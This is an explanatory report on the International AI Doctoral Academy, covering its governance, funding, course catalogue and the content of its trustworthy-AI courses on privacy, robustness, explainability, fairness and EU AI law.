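# The course catalogue of the International AI Doctoral Academy and its teaching on trustworthy AI and AI ethics

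## What the academy is and who runs it

The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) is a European association of universities, research institutes and companies that open their PhD-level courses in artificial intelligence to one another's students, and often to anyone who wants to attend. It dates from 2021, and the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki in Greece coordinates it. AIDA has no campus and awards no degrees. Its lecturers work for universities and other institutions, and its main product is a catalogue of the courses they have volunteered to open.

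What the catalogue teaches about the ethics and safety of AI therefore depends a good deal on who comes forward. The usual European heading for those subjects is trustworthy AI. The term got its official meaning in 2019, when a group of experts whom the European Commission had appointed published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Trustworthy AI, in their definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and they spelled this out in seven requirements:

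- human agency and oversight: people understand a system well enough to make their own decisions about it, and can step in or overrule it
- technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, works accurately and reliably, and has a fallback for when something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance: the system protects personal data, and its operators control the quality of the data and who can see them
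- transparency: developers can trace and explain what the system does, and people know that they are dealing with a machine
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system treats groups of people without unfair bias and is accessible to all of them
- societal and environmental well-being: developers take account of effects on society, democracy and the environment
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can get redress

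There is no separate heading here for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The closest headings are oversight and robustness.

### Why five projects founded one academy

In 2020 the EU was funding five AI projects under ICT-48, a Horizon 2020 call meant to build a network of European centres of excellence in AI. Four were research networks. AI4Media worked on AI for the media and society, ELISE on machine learning, HumanE-AI-Net on systems that enhance human intelligence instead of replacing it, and TAILOR on trustworthy AI. The fifth, VISION, coordinated the other four and dealt with the Commission.

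The projects had contractual obligations in AI education. *IAIDA organisation and curriculum design* (Pitas, Koroni and colleagues, 2021) lists AI4Media's four-year targets: more than 25 PhD students funded by the project and more than 30 funded from elsewhere, over 100 secondments (working stays at another institution or a company), four summer schools, and more than 30 new or improved courses. If each of the five projects had set up its own doctoral programme to meet targets like these, they would presumably have competed for many of the same lecturers and students.

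AI4Media began the work of setting up the academy. Its team held four calls with people from the other projects, looked for overlapping tasks, and wrote down the minimum that most prospective members would have to agree on. That document grew into the Memorandum of Understanding that AIDA's members sign. VISION was the first of the other projects to adopt the idea, so Pitas and colleagues credit it and AI4Media jointly with starting the academy. By February 2021, ELISE and HumanE-AI-Net had also joined, while TAILOR had people on the committees but had not formally signed up. AI4Media later counted all five as founders.

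The academy opened on 3 November 2021 with 67 partners (50 universities and 17 research institutes and companies), according to *AIDA*, an announcement by Idiap, a research institute that co-founded the academy.

The early plans were more ambitious than the academy that resulted. Pitas and colleagues wrote of "multidisciplinary PhD degrees", and AI4Media's formal objective was a world-recognised PhD programme. Even in 2024, the project's final summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, still misleadingly described AIDA as a PhD programme on AI. Under the memorandum, only the university where a student is registered awards the degree. AIDA issues a Certificate of Course Attendance, which records the courses a student has attended and, according to the memorandum, "is NOT a degree".

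### The Memorandum of Understanding

The terms below date from February 2021, when the text was in its last round of legal preparation and still unsigned. Details may have changed since then.

In the memorandum, members undertake to coordinate their training of PhD students and postdocs, mainly by admitting them to one another's courses, and to find ways for universities to share teaching materials and other assets. They also want AIDA to become a world-level reference for AI education. Their most ambitious aim is a charter under which European universities would share, accredit and recognise one another's doctoral education in AI. The memorandum only "envisages" future efforts towards such a charter, and for now each university decides whether to give credit for a course taken elsewhere.

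An institution can join in several ways. Full members are universities with PhD studies in AI, either in the EU or in an associated country, meaning a country outside the EU that takes part in its research programmes by agreement. The founding members are simply the full members from the five projects that signed at the outset. Universities from the rest of the world can become associate members, and research institutes and companies can become research and industry members. (Idiap calls itself a founding member although it is a research institute, so either the signed text or the everyday usage was looser than the draft.)

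The distinction matters mostly for voting. AIDA's highest body is the General Assembly, where each full member has one representative and decisions need a majority of those present. A company or an American university can send students and organise events, but it has no vote there. The Assembly elects a five-member Management Board, which runs the academy and approves its yearly budget. It also elects a coordinator, the university that hosts the administration. The Board and the coordinator both serve for four years. The coordinator's representative chairs the Assembly, the Management Board and the Research and Innovation Board, a group of outside experts that advises the academy. Members of every type help elect this advisory board.

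Each project had one seat on the first Management Board. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan represented ELISE, Mohamed Chetouani of Sorbonne University HumanE-AI-Net, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University TAILOR, and Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork VISION. AI4Media's non-voting seat went to Ioannis Pitas, a computer vision researcher at Thessaloniki who had led the work of setting up the academy. The universities elected the Board, but until the end of 2024 only project representatives could stand for election, and Board members had to report AIDA's decisions back to their projects. In effect, the five projects ran AIDA jointly for its first three years.

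The memorandum also named the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki as coordinator for the first four-year term. Pitas has remained chair since. A biography on *AI at AUTh*, the university's page for a public event in May 2026, still lists him as chair, although his professorship ended in 2025 and he is now a senior researcher. The memorandum allows retired professors to represent a university. If the first term began with the launch in November 2021, it ended in late 2025, so the university has probably either won a second term or stayed on as coordinator until the next vote.

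Members take on few obligations. Universities must open some courses to AIDA's students, but on "fair own terms", so they choose the subject, the fee and the number of places. A member may refuse to carry out any decision that conflicts with national law or its own internal rules, and it can leave on six months' notice. The Assembly can expel a member only for breaching the memorandum, and only in very exceptional cases. These loose terms must have made it easier to sign up dozens of institutions quickly. They also do not require members to teach any particular subject, so AIDA can invite a member to offer a course in AI ethics but has no obvious way to get one if the member would rather offer another course in computer vision.

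### Who pays

Membership creates no financial obligation in principle, and each member bears its own costs. Under the memorandum, the institution that gives a course pays for running it, and the student or the institution where the student is enrolled pays for taking part. Exceptions are possible.

In the first years, money for the remaining shared costs of administration, the website and publicity came primarily from the five projects, under special provisions that lasted until 31 December 2024. Donations and sponsorship were possible extras. AI4Media also funded in-person visits of one to three months by young researchers to other institutions, through its Junior Fellows exchange programme. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which summarises AI4Media's last year, the programme funded 88 exchanges. The project had aimed for more than 100 secondments, so it fell somewhat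 short unless it also counted secondments outside the programme.

AI4Media ended in August 2024 and the special provisions four months later. Since then AIDA has had to look for other funding, and one source is the fees for its events. When the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki announced a summer symposium with AIDA for July 2025, the organisers wrote that registration fees would cover the costs and that any surplus would fund AIDA's management and activities. They named no sum, and there may not have been a surplus. Research projects are still involved too, and several gave the symposium technical sponsorship, including TEMA, an EU project that Pitas coordinates. AIDA probably needs fairly little money, because the host pays for the lecturer's time, which is the expensive part of any course.

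### How large it is

Courses in AIDA's catalogue vary widely in length. A PhD short course lasts up to about 16 hours, usually online and spread over one or a few days. *Join the new AIDA online short course* (Efi P, 2025) advertised a typical one, an online introduction to deep learning taught from nine to five on a single day by a lecturer from the University of Debrecen in Hungary. A semester course is an ordinary university course of 40 to 70 hours.

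Universities compare such courses in ECTS credits, the units of the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System. A full year of study is 60 credits, and one credit stands for 25 to 30 hours of work, including independent study. In the scale that Pitas and colleagues set out in 2021, a semester course is worth five to seven credits, a 16-hour short course 1.5, and a four-hour "very short" course half a credit. On this scale, a short course involves around 40 hours of work, so a student would spend more time on it outside the lectures than in them.

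At the start, in February 2021, the AI4Media partners had opened 4 semester courses, 11 short courses and 6 web courses. The academy's membership grew slowly from 67 partners at the launch. FE News' *European funded projects successfully launched an International Doctoral Academy on Artificial Intelligence* later reported 73 members, and by August 2024 CORDIS listed 80, along with 160 lecturers, 243 students, 82 courses and more than 320 educational resources such as slides and recordings.

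AIDA's own count a year later was quite different. *Call for Fall 2025 / Winter 2026 AIDA course or seasonal school proposals* (Efi P, 2025) was sent out on 17 September 2025 under the names of Pitas and Stefano Berretti of the University of Florence. It gives totals over the previous four years of 55 short courses and 44 semester courses with more than 3,500 registrants, and 14 summer schools with another 700.

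The course totals, 82 and 99, differ because the counts were taken a year of teaching apart. The gap between 243 students and 3,500 registrants has more to do with who was counted. The 243 are most likely AIDA Students, meaning PhD students, postdocs or possibly qualified master's students who belong to a member institution and have registered with the academy. Many courses are also open to people who are not AIDA Students. A third figure supports this reading. In August 2024, when the CORDIS count closed, AI4Media reported that more than 2,000 students, researchers and professionals had attended AIDA's courses. Even if all 243 had attended, they would have made up only about an eighth of that audience.

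Outsiders mainly attend the shorter formats. Semester courses are open only to AIDA Students, according to AI4AGRI's *AIDA a European initiative aimed at promoting PhD level AI education* (2024).

The earlier figure of 2,000 counts people who attended, while the later figure of 3,500 counts people who registered, so the difference doesn't show that attendance grew by three quarters in a year. Free online courses tend to lose many people between registration and attendance. It is also unclear whether someone who signed up for three courses counts once or three times. If the 2025 figures count registrations rather than individual people, they come to about 35 per course and 50 per summer school, a normal size for a graduate class. AIDA reaches a few thousand people, but only a few hundred of them have any formal tie to it.

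### The academy in 2026

The memorandum is valid for five years, from 2021 to 2026, and the General Assembly can extend it. The five years ended in November 2026 if counted from the launch, or end this month if counted by calendar year. It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted for an extension, and no announcement of one is easy to find.

AIDA kept working after the project funding ended. Besides its autumn 2025 courses, it ran its free online AI Excellence Lectures. In *Live free 'AIDA AI Excellence e-Lecture' by Dr. Long Pham*, Efi P (2025) announced a lecture for 9 December 2025 on how postgraduates can use the EU's shared platform of AI datasets, models and tools.

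Public information about AIDA's activity in 2026 is sparser and mostly concerns one event. AIDA and the University of Debrecen invited students and professionals to a five-day summer symposium and school in Debrecen from 24 to 28 August, with remote participation at the same price. University of Debrecen's *AIDA AICET2026 Call for Participation* set the fee at 240 euros, or 200 for members of higher education institutions and 180 for AIDA Students. The preliminary schedule in University of Debrecen's *AIDA AICET 2026* combined plenary talks with day-long workshops by the chip maker Nvidia and, on the last two days, an academic conference. Pitas, Berretti and Chetouani were all due to speak, and the certificates of attendance were to come from Thessaloniki. Both documents predate the event, so they show what AIDA had planned but don't establish whether it took place as announced or how many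 people came.

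## How a course enters the catalogue and what a student gets

AIDA's first catalogue consisted mostly of courses that universities were already teaching. In its first six months, AI4Media asked its academic partners to voluntarily open their courses to outside students, on their own terms. They offered 21 courses of various lengths, and Pitas and colleagues counted only six new or improved courses at that point. Some entries gave little more than a title. The curriculum listed one short course on explainability (methods for showing why a model gave a particular output) at 1.5 credits, with "TBD" for the host, lecturer and syllabus.

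The memorandum required members to open some courses, and the first plan for collecting them was also limited to members. Lecturers from the partner universities would get accounts on AIDA's website and post their courses there, and moderators would edit and approve the entries.

By spring 2022, AIDA was already inviting course proposals from lecturers outside its membership. The call that Efi P sent out in September 2025 was open to any qualified professor, postdoc or senior AI researcher with a PhD, whether or not their university belonged to AIDA. But only people at member institutions can become AIDA Students.

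### What the committee sees

A lecturer applies by filling in a form and emailing it to AIDA. The undated version that AIDA circulated has 14 items, most of them practical: the host institution, the number of hours, the dates, the language, the fee, whether there is an exam. The lecturer describes the course content in one paragraph. The form has no field for a syllabus, a reading list, the lecturer's CV or the number of ECTS credits.

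The form goes to AIDA's Educational Planning Committee. At the time, its members were Pitas and three people from the University of Florence: Alberto Del Bimbo, who chaired it, Pietro Pala and Stefano Berretti. Berretti has since become chair. He and Pitas work mainly on computer vision, so a proposal on AI law or ethics would go to at least two people from a rather different field.

The committee decides quickly. In 2022 it allowed six days between the deadline and its decisions, and in 2024 it allowed 18 days over the summer, according to that year's call from AIDA. In 2025 there was no deadline. Efi P (2025) sent the first version of *CALL for Fall 2025 / Winter 2026 AIDA course proposals* on 4 September, three days after the official start of the semester it was meant to fill. The second version followed two weeks later and added seasonal schools.

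AIDA does not appear to have published its criteria for accepting a course or the number of proposals it rejects. The closest it comes is a remark in *Invited Lectures, Tutorials, Short Courses, Workshops*, a page about its July 2025 summer event, that lecturers are typically PhD holders "as per AIDA course quality guidelines", but those guidelines are hard to find. The form gives the committee one paragraph and a name, which is probably enough to check that the lecturer is qualified and that the subject fits, but not much else.

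 AIDA's own promotional page still offers organisers an ["AIDA seal of quality"], in the words of AIDA.

### Fees and publicity

The lecturer or the host sets the fee. On the application form, AIDA warns that free courses tend to have many no-shows and suggests a nominal fee to discourage them. A host that charges should give AIDA Students better terms, such as a discount, the rate its own students pay, or a few free places for those who apply first. The committee has to agree to these terms.

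The saving can be small. At the August 2026 summer event in Debrecen, AIDA Students paid 60 euros less than the full fee but only 20 euros less than anyone else from a university. Many short courses are free for everyone, so the preferential terms don't save AIDA Students any money on them.

In return, AIDA mainly gives the lecturer publicity. It lists accepted courses on its website and advertises them free of charge through its own mailing lists and those of the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki. AIDA's *AICET2025 Lecture/Special Session/Tutorial/Short Course Proposal Form* puts the reach of these channels at more than 50,000 AI scientists. That figure is hard to check, but the lists do seem to bring in registrations. One lecturer, D. Karatzas, told AIDA that 120 of the 180 people who registered for a short course on computer vision and language had come through them, some within hours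 of the announcement.

AIDA encourages courses of 5 to 16 hours. On the 2021 credit scale, a student would need at least four of these to match one semester course. AIDA still welcomes semester courses, but they are harder to open to outside students, because the host has to fit those students into a class with projects and exams. In February 2023, Pitas offered AIDA Students two of Thessaloniki's semester courses and planned to accept up to five students. They would study remotely and in their own time, complete compulsory projects and sit a final exam. He asked for "only serious applications" and strongly discouraged dropping out.

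### Enrolling on a course

In early 2021, students enrolled by email. A student asked to attend a course, the student's supervisor confirmed the request, and the lecturer handled the paperwork at the host university. AIDA has since adopted a simpler process for short courses.

Idiap's online course on trustworthy machine learning in November 2022 is a typical case. According to *An Introduction to Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, the course was free and ran on Zoom for two mornings, six hours in total. Everyone registered with Idiap by email. AIDA Students also had to press the enrolment button on AIDA's page for the course so that it would be included in their AIDA Course Attendance Certificate.

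Under the terms on AIDA's application form, the lecturer must also make sure that the AIDA Students are in AIDA's system before the course starts. At the end, the lecturer records who took part successfully, with or without marks.

AIDA Students and outsiders get nearly the same thing from a short course. The form includes a sample entry for an imaginary course, a free 16-hour one on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without it forgetting how to do earlier ones). Everyone who attended would get a certificate of attendance and could ask for an assessment based on a personal project. AIDA Students would also get a line on the AIDA certificate.

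### Credits and the certificate

That line does not guarantee any ECTS credits. As Pitas and colleagues explained in 2021, the host need not award any, and the student's own institution need not recognise them. A student who needs credits for a doctoral programme has to settle this with that institution, preferably before the course begins.

The memorandum also states that the host of a credit-bearing course should be a full or associate member. This rules out research institutes and companies, and presumably also the non-members whom AIDA now invites, so it is hard to reconcile with the open calls. On a strict reading, Idiap's course could not have carried credit, although it could still go on the certificate.

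AIDA originally planned a more demanding certificate for each of three subject strands: AI core, AI and media, and AI and society. To earn one, a student would need X credits from the core courses of the chosen strand, Y from the core courses of the other strands and Z from electives, for a total of S. Pitas and colleagues left all four numbers for the Management Board to decide. They had not quite settled the rule either, since Z is a minimum in their text and a maximum in the accompanying table.

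The Board probably never fixed the numbers. Published values are hard to find, and the enrolment instructions from 2022 onwards mention no minimum. The strands had changed by April 2025, when AI4Europe's *AI Education Taxonomy and AIDA* (2025) described a curriculum of core and specialised topics, again with no credit requirements. The Debrecen event did go ahead, and Pitas took a similarly relaxed view there. In the University of Debrecen's *Professional Exchange on Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2026, he calls the curriculum "a broad collection" of courses from which a university can put together a programme. The certificate seems to have remained a list of courses attended, and its value depends on how a supervisor or employer judges the individual courses.

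### Nvidia's courses at Debrecen

Some of the teaching material in the catalogue comes from outside the universities. Nvidia's training arm, the Deep Learning Institute, produces ready-made one-day workshops. University of Debrecen's *Nvidia Deep Learning Institute* lists three members of the informatics faculty whom Nvidia has certified to teach them. Debrecen offers some of these workshops to students through AIDA.

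One of them, "Fundamentals of Deep Learning", was an AIDA short course that András Hajdu taught in February 2023. The announcement, *AIDA Short Courses* (2023), divides the day into three two-hour blocks, the first on the mechanics of deep learning, the second on pre-trained models and recurrent networks, and the third on a project in which participants classify objects in images. The workshop ran again in October 2025, with his colleague László Kovács teaching, and Efi P sent out an invitation three days beforehand.

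A second workshop covers diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. AIDA advertised it for two dates in 2024, free for university students and staff, and it ran again at the summer event in 2025. Participants who complete a programming exercise on Nvidia's platform receive a certificate signed by Nvidia, according to the course page from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki. This certificate is arguably better evidence of learning than AIDA's own, because participants have to pass a test to get it.

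These workshops cost AIDA almost nothing. The headline of the University of Debrecen's *Thousands of students participate in the Faculty of Informatics' international summer courses* (2024) indicates that Debrecen has a large audience of its own, and it would very likely run the workshops anyway. They are also easy to repeat, because any certified instructor can teach the material. But Nvidia chooses the subjects, and it has an obvious interest in training people to build on its chips. None of the 16 workshops on Debrecen's list in March 2023 was about ethics, fairness or the safety of AI systems.

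Universities can add existing material on those subjects in the same way. In summer 2024 AIDA listed "Ethics & STICs", a free open online course from Paris-Saclay University on the ethics of information technology. But someone has to make such a course first, and no company has as strong a reason to supply one as Nvidia has to supply workshops on deep learning.

### The weak points of voluntary supply

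AIDA can add a course within days and at almost no cost, which is an advantage in a field that changes quickly. A conventional doctoral programme would usually need to find a lecturer, a budget and a place in the timetable first.

The committee can choose only among the proposals it receives. The calls of 2022, 2024 and 2025 ask for courses on AI and related fields but do not list subjects missing from the catalogue. AIDA came closer to guiding the choice of subjects for its 2025 summer event. The organisers listed 24 topics, including trustworthy AI, explainable AI, and AI ethics and governance, and were willing to pay some lecturers' travel costs if the budget allowed. Nothing similar seems to exist for ordinary courses, where the host pays the costs.

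A course can also leave the catalogue as easily as it entered. Each call covers one semester, and a lecturer who changes jobs or loses interest has no obligation to offer the course again. Semester courses are more likely to be offered again because a university usually teaches them every year for its own students. Specialised short courses like Idiap's, which make up much of the teaching on trustworthy AI, depend on a few researchers having the time.

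The quality of the courses is hard to judge because AIDA does not seem to have published completion rates or student feedback. The EU's summary of AI4Media's last year, CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*, gives the number of members, lecturers, students and courses, but not how many students finished a course. AI4Media planned four reports on the academy, but only two are on its public list. The later one, *Report on European AI branding and excellence spreading (D9.3)* (2023), is mainly about events and lecture series, judging by its summary. The warnings about no-shows and dropouts suggest that a fair number of people don't finish. AIDA could probably calculate a completion rate at least for its own students, because lecturers are meant to record in its system who enrolled and who took part successfully.

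## What the trustworthy AI and ethics courses teach

AIDA's teaching on these subjects ranges from a single lecture to a full semester. The table lists the offerings for which at least the host and the lecturers are public.

| Course | Host and lecturers | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Learning and Explainable AI | University of Florence: P. Frasconi | in the 2021 catalogue, no date | short course, 1.5 credits |
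| Explainability and Interpretability in Machine Learning | HES-SO Valais: Henning Müller, Mara Graziani | spring 2021, no exact date | short course, 1.5 credits |
| Explainability in Machine Learning | University of Bordeaux and CNRS: Jenny Benois-Pineau, Georges Quénot | spring 2021, no exact date | not stated |
| AI Ethics and Regulation | KU Leuven: P. Valcke, A. Vedder | spring semester, in the 2021 catalogue | semester course, 5 credits |
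| IP/IT Law and Emerging Technologies | KU Leuven: D. Burk | spring semester, in the 2021 catalogue | short course, 1.5 credits |
| AI Ethics and Fairness in Link-Based Recommender Systems | Universitat Pompeu Fabra: Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo | almost certainly 2022 | 4 hours |
| An Introduction to Trustworthy Machine Learning | Idiap: Sina Sajadmanesh, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, Daniel Gatica-Perez | 23–24 November 2022 | 6 hours |
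| Trustworthy AI in Practice | KInIT: Juraj Podroužek, Matúš Mesarčík | 3 and 17 March 2023 | two sessions, hours not stated |
| Ethics & STICs | Paris-Saclay University: Thomas Baudel | 1 June–5 July 2024 | five weeks online |
| Bias & Fairness in AI Systems | AIDA's summer event in Thessaloniki: Eirini Ntoutsi | 17 July 2025 | one lecture |

The first five rows come from the catalogue that Pitas and colleagues published in February 2021. That catalogue listed planned courses, and it is hard to confirm that all five ran.

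### Privacy and robustness

Despite its broad title, Idiap's course covered only two of the EU's seven requirements, privacy and robustness. The first morning was about stopping a trained model from revealing the personal data it learned from. The second was mostly about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong.

The main idea of the first morning was differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output of an algorithm. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

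P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less an observer can work out about any one person from the output.

A survey with coin tosses is a simple example. Researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, and each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again, and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A person who has cheated therefore answers yes with probability 3/4, and a person who hasn't with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single yes is only weak evidence that the person cheated, but the researchers can still estimate the share who have. If the true share is p, the expected share of yeses is 0.25 + 0.5p, so 400 yeses suggest that about 30% have cheated.

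Privacy weakens with repetition. If the researchers ask the same people again, with new coin tosses, the factor rises to 9 and ε doubles to about 2.2. This is a serious problem in machine learning, because training goes through the same data many times. The standard solution is to cap the influence of each person's data on every model update and then add random noise. The course's GitHub repository also lists Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes it easier to track the total privacy loss. It uses a different measure of the distance between the two output distributions, and the bounds on that measure simply add up across training steps.

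The second morning's syllabus distinguished two types of adversarial example. A norm-bounded example is the original input plus a change whose size, measured by a norm, stays below a fixed limit. If no pixel value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, most people would hardly notice the difference. A content-based example has no such limit, so the change can be large, such as a new colour for a wall, as long as the picture still looks natural.

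The course's stated aim, in the notice from SCAI, was to teach adversarial examples "for privacy protection", although engineers usually treat them as an attack and the course also covered defences against them. A person could alter a photo before posting it so that friends see the same scene but an automatic classifier can't tell where it was taken. This protection is much weaker than differential privacy, where the inequality above holds whatever the observer knows or tries later. An altered photo may fool some classifiers but not others, and a platform can retrain its classifier on altered photos.

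Florence's planned course would have approached the same attacks from the defender's side. The first part was to cover evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, and poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data. The second part was to cover ways of interpreting a model. At 1.5 credits for both subjects, the course could not have covered either in much depth.

### Explainability

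The two dedicated courses on explainability, from HES-SO Valais in Switzerland and the University of Bordeaux, appeared in the spring 2021 programme without a syllabus. Nothing more about the Bordeaux course seems to be public. Exercises that Mara Graziani, then a PhD student at HES-SO, wrote for a course that same semester are a good clue to what the HES-SO course taught. The exercise page does not mention AIDA, so it may have been a separate course, but the lecturer, subject and semester match.

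The exercises in Graziani's *Introduction to AI Interpretability* cover three methods for models that classify images:

- Feature visualisation starts from a meaningless image and adjusts it step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The result gives an idea of what that part responds to.
- Grad-CAM produces a heatmap over a particular image. It calculates how much the score for a class depends on each of the network's internal feature maps, adds the maps up with those weights, and so marks the regions that counted in favour of the class.
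- Regression Concept Vectors test whether a model relies on something a specialist can measure, such as the size of cell nuclei. The method looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that tracks the measurement, then checks how much the output changes along it.

Graziani applied the last method to microscope images of breast tissue. This is a good example for teaching because a pathologist can say whether the size of the nuclei should matter. A heatmap only shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, so it could highlight the right region even if the model relied on an irrelevant feature there.

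A more general course in the 2021 catalogue, the University of Côte d'Azur's five-credit, semester-long "Advanced Deep Learning", also listed interpreting deep networks and mitigating bias among its topics.

### Fairness

The best-documented teaching on fairness is the lecture by Eirini Ntoutsi of the Bundeswehr University Munich. The audience may not have seen all of Ntoutsi's about 60 slides, *Bias & Fairness in AI Systems* (2025), because they are labelled "extended version" and AIDA defined a lecture at this event as one hour.

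Ntoutsi traces unfair results to every stage of building a system. Historical data can reflect inequalities, such as the small number of women in IT jobs. Some groups may be missing from the training data or from the benchmarks that developers test on. A model can also do harm when people use it for the wrong purpose, such as when a judge uses a score for the risk of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence.

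Leaving out race or sex doesn't solve the problem, because other data can stand in for them. Ntoutsi's example is Amazon's same-day delivery. Bloomberg found that in six major US cities the service left out areas where most residents were Black. Amazon said it had not used race. It had chosen areas by cost and efficiency, including the share of Prime members and the distance to a warehouse.

The lecture then defines fairness. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Formally, the distance between the model's outputs for two people, D(M(x), M(y)), must not exceed a constant times the distance between the people, d(x, y). The second distance is hard to define because someone has to decide which differences between, for example, two job applicants should count.

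Group fairness is easier to measure. Ntoutsi gives three definitions:

- Demographic parity (statistical parity on the slides): each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: among people who actually deserve the favourable decision, each group receives it at the same rate.
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and the groups also have the same rate of false positives, meaning favourable decisions for people who do not deserve them.

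These can lead to different judgments of the same model. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, half of each group are qualified, and the company hires 30 from each. Its model was trained mostly on men's applications, so it picks out qualified men reliably but chooses among the women more or less at random.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
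| Hired | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified and hired | 30 | 15 |
| Share of all applicants hired | 30% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants hired | 60% | 30% |

Demographic parity holds, since the company hires 30% of each group. Equal opportunity fails, because a qualified man is twice as likely to be hired as a qualified woman. Equalised odds also fails, because the company hires 15 unqualified women and no unqualified men.

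Ntoutsi sorts the remedies by the stage at which they apply. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by flipping the labels of a few borderline cases. In-processing changes the training objective, so that the model minimises its errors plus a penalty for unfairness, with a weight that sets the balance between the two. Post-processing moves the threshold for a favourable decision without changing the model.

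Moving the threshold would work badly in the hiring example. To give qualified women the same 60% chance, the company would have to hire 60 women, half of them unqualified, and demographic parity would then fail. The underlying problem is that the model has too little information about women. Ntoutsi cites Dutta and colleagues (2019), who argue that the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy may come from poorer data about one group, and that collecting better data can reduce it.

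Better data can't remove every conflict between definitions of fairness. If a share p of a group is qualified, the company hires a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of that group, where TPR is the hiring rate among the qualified and FPR the rate among the unqualified. Equalised odds requires TPR and FPR to be the same for both groups, while demographic parity requires their overall hiring rates to match. If the groups differ in p, both conditions can hold only when TPR equals FPR, which means the company hires qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. No useful model can satisfy both definitions in that case. Ntoutsi concludes that developers must choose a definition to suit the context, and that no definition is neutral.

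A model can look fair to women and fair to Black people but still be unfair to Black women. Checking for this requires enough data on each combination of traits, but one widely used income dataset has 22,856 records for older white men and only 555 for young Black women.

The Pompeu Fabra course covered fairness in recommender systems. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's page gives its dates as Thursday 10 and Friday 11, with no month or year, and its times in Central European Time, which is winter time. Since AIDA's launch, the 10th has fallen on a Thursday in winter time only in February, March and November 2022. Baeza-Yates's other talks also fit 2022. ELLIS Alicante's *AI Ethics* (2021), from November 2021, lists four "current specific challenges", while UPC's *Talk "Ethical Challenges in AI"* (2022), from March 2022, lists five, as the AIDA course did.

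Baeza-Yates taught the first session, which lasted two and a half hours. It began with five challenges: discrimination, "phrenology" (predictions about people from their biometric data), unfair online commerce, "stupid models", and the careless use of computing power, with large language models as an example. It then covered more general difficulties, including the excess of ethical principles, cultural differences and regulation. According to the course page, the choice of examples reflects personal bias.

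Castillo's 90-minute session was narrower and more technical. It covered how a social network predicts which people to suggest to each other, using either a scoring rule or a trained model, and how to evaluate the suggestions. It then covered who benefits from them. If the members of one group mostly befriend each other, the system may recommend that group more often. The group's members then gain more connections, which can lead to still more recommendations.

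### Ethics and law

KU Leuven's "AI Ethics and Regulation" is by far the longest course in the table. Its five credits correspond to 125 to 150 hours of work, about 20 times the teaching hours of Idiap's course. The 2021 syllabus covers the ethical and legal requirements of trustworthy AI under the headings of autonomy and personhood, safety and security, justice, and enforcement. It also includes dual use (technology with both civilian and military applications), a comparison of EU and non-EU approaches, and case studies on the media and fake news. The university's shorter course on IP and IT law deals with intellectual property, liability and data protection, and covers nanotechnology, neurotechnology, biotechnology and robotics as well as AI.

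Podroužek and Mesarčík's course had a more practical aim. In March 2023 the pair, who work at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, taught PhD students how to assess an AI system with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire published in 2020 by the expert group behind the EU's seven requirements. A development team goes through questions under each requirement, discusses where its system falls short and decides what to change. ALTAI is voluntary and has no pass mark. According to KInIT's *AIDA online course*, participants would gain "a general understanding" of this process and of existing and future law.

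A later KInIT course, not part of AIDA, shows in more detail how to teach with ALTAI. KInIT's *ESSAI 2025* describes five lectures for a European summer school. One uses the questionnaire to examine whether a system could manipulate its users or lead them to rely on it too much, then explains what the law requires on human oversight. Another covers transparency and fairness in much the same way. In the last lecture, students learn to rate each ethical risk by its likelihood, its severity and people's exposure to it, and to make someone responsible for dealing with it.

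The legal content of the AIDA courses has aged faster than the rest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after KU Leuven's syllabus appeared, and the Act was still a draft when KInIT taught it in 2023. The EU adopted the final version on 13 June 2024, so anything the KInIT course taught about which systems the Act would ban, which it would treat as high-risk and what their providers would have to do is now unreliable. The final Act also has a chapter, absent from the Commission's proposal, on general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. The 2021 outline of the IP and IT law course also predates the new product liability rules the EU adopted in 2024, which explicitly cover software. KU Leuven has presumably updated its teaching since, but students who find recordings or slides from 2023 should check them against the Act.

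ALTAI has held up better, and KInIT was still teaching it in 2025 alongside the adopted Act.

Baudel's course at Paris-Saclay was running when the EU adopted the Act, but there is no sign that it covered the law in any detail. AIDA's invitation lists AI among the course's subjects. It also contrasts bioethics, which often comes down to "who are we?", with the ethics of technology, which more often asks "where are we going?". The course was open to all PhD students and researchers in information and communication sciences. A full syllabus is hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the five weeks concerned AI.

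### Methods and orientation

Idiap's course and Graziani's exercises are the most directly useful to someone who builds models, because both include code. Idiap had a hands-on tutorial each day, and Graziani's notebooks run in a web browser and let students load their own models. Six hours is probably enough for a PhD student to train a first differentially private model and understand what its ε means.

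Ntoutsi's lecture is in between. The slides have no exercises, but they give exact definitions and point to free software libraries, such as Fairlearn and AIF360, that calculate fairness measures. A student who knows how to train a classifier could check one for equal opportunity the same day. Castillo's session may have been similar, since it covered how recommenders work and how to evaluate them, but the public outline mentions no exercises.

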